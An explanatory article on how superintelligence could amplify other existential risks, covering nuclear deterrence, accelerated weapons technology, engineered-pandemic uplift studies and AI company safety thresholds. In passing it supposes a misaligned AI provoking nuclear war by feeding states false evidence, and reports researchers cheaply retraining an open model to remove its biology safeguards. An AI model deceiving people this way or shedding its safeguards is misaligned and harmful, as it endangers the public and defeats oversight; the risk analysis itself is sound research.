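# How superintelligence could make other existential risks worse

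## What does it mean for superintelligence to amplify another risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People who study these risks usually sort them by cause, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They include superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than the best humans or human organisations at nearly all cognitive work, mainly because it might seize control of the future against human wishes. Superintelligence amplifies another risk when it raises the probability of a catastrophe whose immediate cause is something other than AI seizing control. Even a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners told it to do might make nuclear war more likely, give more people the means to cause a pandemic, or let a government keep power permanently.

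### Existential risk, superintelligence and equilibrium

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined it in his book *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest example, but a collapse or a tyranny would also count if humanity never recovered from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment from catastrophes that people could recover from, and says that the number of deaths alone cannot determine whether a catastrophe is existential.

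"Risk" also has several meanings. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists four: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the damage. Amplification is a claim about probability. Saying that superintelligence raises nuclear risk means that it makes a nuclear catastrophe more likely, whereas calling superintelligence a nuclear risk describes it as a cause.

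Superintelligence would probably arrive by way of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems help engineers write better AI software and design better chips, and the improved systems then help more. Researchers call this rapid, self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion. Its speed matters as much as its end point, because treaties, vaccines and military doctrines take years to adjust. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a hundred years of technological progress could fit into ten if companies keep scaling AI and nobody agrees to slow down. They also report the sceptics' reply that even a brilliant idea has to get through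 procurement and production before it changes anything.

A political equilibrium is a settled arrangement that no party expects to gain by breaking alone. Take mutual nuclear deterrence. Two hostile states each keep weapons in submarines, silos and mobile launchers, enough that some would survive a surprise attack and devastate the attacker. This ability to answer is second-strike capability. Neither state has to trust the other; each only has to work out that striking first would go badly. Suppose that a successful disarming strike would bring a gain *G*, that retaliation would bring a loss *L*, and that *s* is the chance that enough weapons survive to retaliate. Striking is then worse than leaving things alone whenever

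$$sL > (1-s)G$$

If *L* is 99 times *G*, any survival chance *s* above 1% is enough to deter. This is why deterrence has looked stable, but it fails if something pushes *s* close to zero or convinces either side that this has happened. The calculation also leaves out fear, which makes deterrence weaker. A state that expects an attack loses something by waiting, so it may strike at odds it would otherwise refuse.

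Domestic politics has equilibria as well. A ruler who needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate cannot push them too far.

### Ord's idea of a risk factor

An asteroid is an existential risk because it could end humanity directly. Ord uses "risk factor" for a situation or event that acts through other dangers, making existential catastrophe more likely or leaving people less able to respond to one. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) apply this idea to AI. They propose that even without superintelligence, AI's already documented effects can magnify older sources of existential risk.

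Ord's standard example is war between great powers. He put it as a thought experiment in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Imagine pressing a button that rules out any such war for the next century. However far total existential risk falls, that is the size of the factor. In symbols, let *C* be an existential catastrophe within the period and *f* the level of the factor:

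$$\text{contribution} = \Pr(C \mid f = f_{\text{now}}) - \Pr(C \mid f = f_{\min})$$

Here *f*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest level anyone could achieve, and the "present" level, *f*<sub>now</sub>, is the level the world is on course for. So great-power war can score highly even if the great powers are not fighting today (Ord guesses that such war accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk this century), and superintelligence can score highly even if it does not exist yet.

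*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, by the pseudonymous researcher poppinfresh (2022), describes three ways such conflict could raise existential risk. Tension alone, without any fighting, can stop governments from cooperating against pandemics and can speed up weapons programmes. A war can destroy civilisation directly. Or a war can leave the survivors so weak that the next disaster wipes them out. World War II killed about 75 million people, 3% of the world's population, yet poppinfresh notes that its effect isn't visible on a graph of total population. A war that ended humanity would therefore need a scale, a strategy or a kind of weapon that past wars lacked. Because frightened states also build defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once, poppinfresh is unsure whether tension alone raises or lowers the risk.

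Contributions to risk measured in Ord's way overlap, so they need not add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a war and an engineered pathogen, and has a 1% chance of happening. Eliminating either one would remove the whole 1%, so each contribution is one percentage point, and together they add up to twice the actual risk. The contributions of superintelligence and great-power war will overlap in the same way wherever superintelligence does harm by causing such a war.

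The effect of amplification also depends on how large the other risk was to begin with, as Ord told Wiblin and colleagues. Suppose a condition has a one in 20 chance of arising and would multiply another risk by ten. If that risk started at one in 10,000, the condition adds 1/20 × 9/10,000, or about one in 22,000. If it started at one in 100, the same condition adds nearly half a percentage point.

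Superintelligence needs one adjustment to the formula. A world without it would also be a world without a superintelligent takeover, so the plain difference mixes two things. Let *O* stand for existential catastrophes that do not come from AI systems seizing control, and *S* for the arrival of superintelligence. Amplification is then

$$\Pr(O \mid S) - \Pr(O \mid \text{not } S)$$

and nothing guarantees that the answer is positive. If superintelligence brought better vaccines and more reliable ways to monitor treaties, it might lower the other risks on balance, in which case it would be what Ord calls a security factor.

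### Two channels

Superintelligence could increase other existential risks in two ways, even if it follows human instructions. It could upset a political equilibrium that now restrains people, or it could make dangerous technologies available sooner or to more people.

In the political channel, a government might ask its superintelligence to track a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers. The system succeeds by combining more sensor data than human analysts could ever process. The rival discovers or suspects this and concludes that few of its weapons would survive an attack. In the next crisis, its leaders believe they must fire first or lose the ability to fire at all. They fire, the other side retaliates with its remaining weapons, and in the worst case civilisation never recovers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the core of this chain in *Thinking About Risks From AI* and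 pointed out that the fighting itself might not involve AI at all.

People dispute several of these links. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible the scenario is. Rendall and colleagues report an objection from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such tracking and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They reply that even a groundless fear of a first strike can make a state quick to launch. The final step is also doubtful. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that when he wrote his book he knew of no established scientific pathway from a war with the existing arsenals to human extinction, nor of a solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation, though he now expects the arsenals to grow.

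The technology channel could start with medical research. A company might let biologists use its superintelligence to develop vaccines and gene therapies. That work could also make methods for redesigning viruses cheap, reliable and easy to copy, until one trained person could do what once took a state laboratory. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but as Ord observes, the more people who could, the greater the chance that one of them would. If each capable person independently has a one in a million chance of trying, a thousand such people give a 0.1% chance of at least one attempt, and a million give 63%. Faster discovery also leaves less time to prepare a defence against each new threat. In the extreme case, described by Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", some discovery might devastate civilisation by default.

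The channels feed each other. A new weapon can unsettle a balance of power, and states that fear war spend more on new weapons.

### How this differs from AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. One way to tell takeover from amplification is to ask whether the danger would remain if engineers could make every system do what its operator wants. Takeover would be ruled out, but the missile crisis and the pandemic would go ahead as before, because people made every fatal decision in them. Rendall and colleagues make a similar distinction about an AI race between the United States and China. They treat a rival pulling ahead and the race triggering a war as familiar dangers of past arms races, whereas losing control to the machines is new.

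In practice the two problems overlap. A misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, could release an engineered pathogen or provoke a war between nuclear powers by feeding each side false evidence about the other. Some safeguards would therefore help with both. For example, a laboratory that refuses to make dangerous DNA sequences hinders both terrorists and a rogue AI. The influence also runs in the opposite direction, because a race that destabilizes deterrence tempts states and companies to skimp on safety, which makes takeover more likely.

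Published estimates do not always separate the risk AI poses directly from its amplification of other risks. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI this century at about one in ten. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA lists five things that figure might cover, from a system that schemes for power to one that destabilises nuclear strategy as a by-product of its ordinary function, and could not tell which of them Ord had included. Adding a separate allowance for amplification to such an estimate may therefore count part of the risk twice.

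### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI policy have often sorted its dangers into misuse, where people put a system to harmful ends, and accident, where a system behaves in ways that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They argued for also examining how technology changes the circumstances in which competent, well-meaning people make decisions, which they called a structural perspective. With an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide. Their historical example is the railways in 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped to bring on a general war even though the railways worked as intended. Historians still argue over how much the railways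 mattered.

The missile crisis has almost entirely structural causes. The tracking system worked, its owners may have wanted it only for defence, and replacing a nervous leader with a calmer one might only have delayed the war. The pandemic ends in misuse, but the rewards for doing biology quickly and sharing the methods are structural causes behind it. Accidents can have structural causes too. An Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an over-sensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars.

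*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a way of looking at risks rather than a fixed category, because structural causes contribute to every sort of harm. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI is "structural". The post does describe "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, a group that closely matches amplification. Its examples include faster progress in biotechnology that ends up in the wrong hands and the loss of second-strike capability. In a later comment, its main author was less keen on the terminology and preferred to say that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture.

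The vocabulary is still useful because it affects where people look for remedies. Screening and access controls might stop the person with the virus. Making the tracking system more obedient or reliable would not have helped prevent the nuclear war. To avoid it, the two states would have had to hide their weapons better or agree on limits.

### AI in late 2026

Researchers do not agree that any system existing in October 2026 is superintelligent, and they disagree even about AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that a few think AGI has already arrived, while many others expect it within a decade. That is much sooner than experts thought in 2023, when a survey of 2,778 of them gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Coding agents, which are AI programs that write and test software, now do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI, and Rendall and colleagues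 think this is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Current systems still have uneven abilities, adversaries can manipulate them with clever inputs, and the tests that measure them are often imprecise. Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence amplifying another risk, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments with today's models, the record of earlier technologies, and reasoning about incentives. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right that much weaker AI can already act as a risk factor, some of the mechanisms should be visible early and on a small scale, though others that do not appear in present systems could still appear in stronger ones.

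## Would superintelligence bring other dangerous technologies sooner?

The usual case that it would has three premises, which AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them.
2. AI will greatly speed up their development.
3. AI will put them within reach of many more people.

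AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk and objections to them, concludes that developing AI poses an existential risk. But someone could accept all the premises and still reject the conclusion, because if AI does more of the world's thinking, it should also speed up work on vaccines, detectors and treaties. The argument needs the further claim that either dangers are worse when they arrive sooner or AI helps destructive people more than it helps everyone else.

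One reason to expect AI to help some projects more than others is that large projects have always needed many willing workers. This handicaps projects that most people would refuse to join and some would fight to stop, such as genocide. If AI did most of the labour, a handful of people could carry out such a project. AI Impacts adds that this argument identifies an effect but not its strength.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is an example of the kind of group that might benefit. In *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Nielsen (2025) recounts how the cult gained more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s while its leaders moved from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one. They bought an Australian sheep station to prospect for uranium, and police later found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. Their attacks killed dozens.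 Most members knew nothing about the weapons work, so the leaders could use only some of them for it. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

### The urn of inventions

Whether catastrophic technologies are possible depends more on nature than on AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

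Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly disapproves of, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few would be willing to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

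"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. That is a lower bar than existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true without any technology threatening humanity's whole future. Bostrom mentions a stricter version that does require an existential catastrophe. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

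| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use enormous destructive force | "Safe first strike": missile submarines are easy to track, so the side that attacks first escapes largely unharmed |
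| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A discovery carries a hidden hazard, and its users cause a disaster by accident | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

In the "easy nukes" type, the more destructive a weapon is, the less easy it has to be to make for civilisation to be at risk. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead produce a pathogen that kills billions in that year, a single success would be enough, and he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. AI could therefore create a vulnerability of this type just by reducing the number of people, the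 training or the time needed to make a known weapon.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The historical examples are near misses at best. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Castle Bravo shows that experts can badly misjudge a new technology, but not that nature contains a surprise big enough to end civilisation.

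Nielsen thinks superintelligence would very probably bring other dangerous technologies sooner. He is most concerned about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that are cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. An acquaintance he respects thinks it extremely unlikely that any exist, and Nielsen admits that neither could prove the other wrong. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though only by spending a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he believes, bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. A claim about degrees of vulnerability is easier to defend than the claim that recipes for ruin exist. It is also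 all that's needed to argue that superintelligence could make other existential risks worse, since a technology can add to those risks without making catastrophe nearly certain.

Bostrom thinks that a general defence against weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that such weapons could be invented but disputes that state surveillance on this scale would help.

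### A century in a decade

If there are black balls, the next question is how quickly superintelligence would draw them. The forecast of a hundred years of progress in ten comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). They start by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. When they wrote, the number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because running costs were falling tenfold and available computing power was rising 2.5-fold. While AI contributes little to research, this growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI contributes as much as people do, which they think likely within two decades, the total would grow mainly because of AI.

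Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field matures and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Accounting for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century's worth of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, or slightly less than double each year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger and AI does not set off a self-reinforcing cycle of software improvements. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which in their model produces more than 300 years' worth of progress.

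That model assumes that progress depends only on thinking. Research also needs experiments that people must run in sequence, drug trials in human patients, laboratory equipment, pilot plants and physical labour. Someone then has to procure materials and manufacture the result, as the sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical limits will slow progress, so they raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario still exceeds that a thousand times over.

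Much depends on the size of this allowance, which is an assumption. An experiment that takes three years would still take three years if there were ten million times as many thinkers. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine made no progress. They also argue that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the data, and that simulations could often replace physical tests in fields such as materials science and synthetic biology. Finally, they suggest that people directed by AI could run many more experiments in parallel, and that robots could later take over this work.

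The point about averages gives little support to the catastrophic-tools argument. A century of progress in mathematics and none in manufacturing might satisfy the forecast without producing any new weapons. The argument depends on how much physical work slows each dangerous field, so the replies about simulation and better-chosen experiments are more relevant.

The evidence so far is mixed. AI has most visibly sped up software engineering, through coding agents. In biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to millions of researcher-years of experimental work. Yet in February 2026 Nielsen saw only "very early signs" that AI might accelerate science as a whole. He said that protein models were increasingly useful for design but still significantly limited, and that virus design was less advanced. The experts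 he had spoken to disagreed sharply about whether anyone would soon be able to specify an organism's properties and receive a working design. Code can be tested in seconds and AlphaFold learned from a large public dataset, so neither success shows that AI can do without slow experiments in fields where data are scarce.

Physical bottlenecks aren't necessarily reassuring either, because some may delay protection more than attack. Slow testing on people is one example, since medicines have to pass safety trials and weapons don't. A bottleneck in heavy manufacturing, however, would delay weapons too.

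### When speed adds risk

Suppose that a century of research produces 100 powerful inventions and that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. These numbers are invented. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

The exponent counts inventions, not years, so the answer is 9.5% whether they take a century or a decade to arrive. Now suppose that ten years' warning would let people halve the danger of each invention, and that only the slow path gives them the warning. The slow path then carries a risk of

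$$1-(1-0.0005)^{100}\approx 4.9\%$$

while the fast path stays at 9.5%. Speed adds risk when protection needs calendar time.

The example also shows why annual risk can mislead. Both paths carry the same total risk, but the fast path produces ten inventions a year and so has about ten times the annual risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe significantly for many years, but they say they are not claiming that faster progress would be worse overall.

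Speed might also increase the number of inventions. Nielsen thinks superintelligence could uncover recipes for ruin that people would otherwise have found centuries later or never. If it added another 100 inventions of the same kind, the fast path's risk would rise to about 18%. Better warning would reduce this extra risk but not remove it.

Some protection against dangerous technologies takes years to develop, but competition can prevent anyone from waiting for it. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years of study. Its leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

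Much protection also depends on people reaching agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster, which would shorten the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI would speed up technology more than people, so a fairer comparison is a century in which technology advances as usual but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Laws, elections and treaty talks would fall behind. Nielsen similarly argues that defence often requires a whole society to coordinate, so it can move only as fast as institutions do.

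However, humanity has usually coped with problems as they appeared. Governments dealt with the hole in the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement. Nielsen considers this record the best sceptical reply to his own argument, but answers that it depends on technology advancing slowly enough for institutions to adapt. A superintelligence could also speed up that adaptation. If it allowed people to do ten years of protective work in one, people on the fast path in the example would get most of the benefit of the warning. That seems believable for designing a vaccine or checking a calculation for errors, but harder to believe for persuading rival governments to accept inspectors or refitting the ventilation in every public building.

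### Wider access and the limits of alignment

Knowing how to make a weapon is often not enough to build one. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee in the 1970s that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, and Nielsen suggests this is because fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, remains hard to get. An AI that explained bomb design to everyone would therefore change less than one that found a cheap way to enrich uranium. Nielsen says easily made nuclear weapons would not be an existential risk on their own, but he doubts that a world with thousands of rogue nuclear actors could avoid nuclear attacks, and small attacks might escalate into a major exchange.

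For dangerous knowledge to spread widely, many people would also need access to the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open whether superintelligent help will be available to everyone or only to a few company leaders and officials. Restricting access to a few people would limit proliferation but give them a great deal of power.

One objection is that an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably acts as its makers intend, would refuse to help someone like an Aum leader. Nielsen accepts that a particular system might refuse, but argues that the danger would remain.

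Knowledge that leads to cures can often also be used to kill. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI that understood nature deeply enough to deliver the benefits would also understand how to cause the harms, so safety would have to come from restrictions on how that knowledge is used. But people disagree about what those restrictions should be. Armed forces and many open-source developers will want fewer of them, and companies will have respectable reasons for exceptions. Restrictions can also be removed. Researchers led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly released language model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology. Once there are enough capable systems in the world, the risk depends on the least restricted one.

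Nielsen compares aligned AI to "safe" matches that won't burn houses. Societies controlled fire by changing building materials, installing alarms and paying fire brigades, rather than by making such matches. By one estimate, the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. He thinks making superintelligence safe will similarly require changing the world around it, which is slower and less profitable than changing the AI itself.

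This argument depends on several superintelligences existing under different owners. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single system or organisation came to dominate the world, its alignment would matter more than anything else. Nielsen replied that he had never denied that alignment could be a goal, only that it was the primary one. In a middle case, a project with a clear lead could have its systems put off hazardous research and work on defences first, though this protection would last only about as long as the lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that a leading country with a comfortable margin could slow down during the period of fastest change.

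An AI can refuse to help develop a dangerous technology only if it recognises the danger. It can recognise the danger in a request to design a nerve agent, but the hazard in a new branch of physics might be as well hidden as the lithium reaction that physicists overlooked before the Castle Bravo test in 1954. A superintelligence should be much better than those physicists at catching such mistakes, but weaker systems that arrive earlier might not be. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some destructive technologies to appear before there is an aligned superintelligence to manage them.

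Nielsen goes further and claims that much alignment work has made catastrophe more likely. Training chatbots on human feedback made them polite, which helped ChatGPT succeed and set off a race to build stronger systems. He calls this a very strong statement and hopes he is wrong. He doesn't estimate how much sooner the work will bring dangerous capabilities, and the harm must be weighed against whatever the same work does to prevent an AI takeover. His claim also assumes that faster progress is more dangerous, so it is only as strong as the argument that protection needs calendar time.

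### Candidate weapons

Martin sorts eight weapons technologies by how soon AI might make them dangerous in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first. Autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research fall in the middle, and advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons come last. Martin rates the report's disaster scenarios by "initial intuition and judgement", so the ordering is best read as an informed guess.

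Drone swarms need the least new science. Engineers can already build winged drones the size of a bumblebee, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a receiver, a control circuit, a battery, actuators and a lethal payload could fit into something the size of a large beetle. One such drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so a government might build the swarm quickly and in secret. Attacking with drones is also currently much cheaper than defending against them. But the hangar calculation covers only the drones' volume, not how they would cross oceans, find their targets or get indoors.

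A state could build a much larger nuclear arsenal without new physics, but it would need a great deal of industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that robots could eventually build factories and more robots with little human labour, so that output might double every few years or even every few months. Growth would start more gradually, because people would have to build the first capable robots. A state could use such an economy to multiply its warheads. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out sunlight, is unlikely even after a full exchange with today's weapons, but much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude larger. It is less clear that new weapon designs would add to the danger. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard projected that a small number of hydrogen bombs salted with cobalt could make the whole world uninhabitable.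 Nobody is known to have built one, and Nielsen doubts that they would be as destructive as Szilard expected.

Orbital weapons would also require heavy industry to build and launch, so better designs alone would not put them in space. A rival might also notice the launches.

Molecular manufacturing, also known as atomically precise manufacturing, is the most speculative of these technologies. It would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place one after another, ideally with a machine that could assemble almost any stable structure. Living cells already build proteins this way, so some form of it is possible. A general-purpose machine would be much harder to build, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to come late in a technology explosion. If it did come, it could matter more than any single weapon, because the same machines could produce drones, pathogens or self-copying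 devices with no natural predators. The difficulty of manufacturing these things would no longer hold back the people who wanted them.

Some dangers might come from technologies other than weapons, such as fusion power. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants generated half as much power as Earth receives from sunlight, their waste heat alone would eventually warm the planet by tens of degrees. Every plant owner would gain from generating a little more power, as in Bostrom's "worse global warming" example.

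Lists like these are likely to miss something. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, one of the founders of nuclear physics, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard, annoyed by a newspaper report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The first atomic bomb exploded less than twelve years later.

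## How much could AI add to the danger of engineered pandemics?

Martin put biological weapons among the earliest dangers AI might bring. Biology is also where researchers have tried hardest to measure uplift, which is how much more a person or group can do with AI than without it. AI could help people with little training make known pathogens, which would increase the number of people who could start an outbreak. It could also help skilled biologists design new pathogens, which could make the worst possible outbreak much worse.

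For existential risk, the help to experts matters more. Humanity has survived every disease so far. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people within a few years, and Europe recovered. Doctors can recognise the known pathogens and have vaccines or drugs for many of them. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill many people. A person trying to design a deadlier pathogen would not be limited to what natural selection produces.

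Wider access to known agents would still add to the danger. More capable people means more attempts, and a severe pandemic could leave civilisation too weak to cope with its next disaster. Some experts may also be willing to develop biological weapons. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Aum Shinrikyo, which also used sarin, had the will and the money to attempt biological attacks, but they failed.

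### Novices in the laboratory

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That did not show whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial, which gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

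The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a virus that does not cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Three of the tasks formed a core series, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed in the AI group and 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily explain the difference.

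The AI group did better on some lesser measures. More of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and they got further through almost every intermediate step. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, and 2.62.

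The interval is wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models on beginners, but weak evidence against a modest one.

One reason the models did not help more, judging from the participants' logs, may be that they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for the task that involved assembling DNA, and beginners could not spot the errors. Their step-by-step instructions for growing cells were usable. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

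Beginners gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting full use out of the models. Both studies used models of the same generation, so a difference in models cannot explain why the laboratory result was so much weaker. Probably, knowing what to do was only part of the difficulty in the laboratory.

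Other evidence points to a larger effect. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's finding that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. Writing a plan is closer to Zhang's tests than to Hong's, although the institute checked in a real laboratory that such plans could work. The institute also says that novices using AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies. That is in tension with Hong's main estimate, though consistent with its uncertainty interval, but outsiders can assess a pre-registered trial more easily than an internal study.

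Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. It is weak evidence about later models, which make fewer of the errors that held the participants back, and about AI that directs automated laboratory equipment. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable trial using that year's models. The trial is also weak evidence about experts, who may gain more from the same model because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the beginners had an easier job than they would in a real project, because they did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the tasks together.

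Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them against two thresholds that roughly match the two kinds of uplift. "CB" stands for chemical and biological. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, the definitions are:

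- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them.
- **CB-2:** the model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. A well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

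In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 judgment is partly a precaution, because Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether any model passes CB-1. It therefore treats its stronger models as if they do and adds filters that block dangerous requests. A month later, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) put Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model for high-volume work, in the same category. If the same happens with openly released models, people will be able to run CB-1 systems on their own machines without a company's filters.

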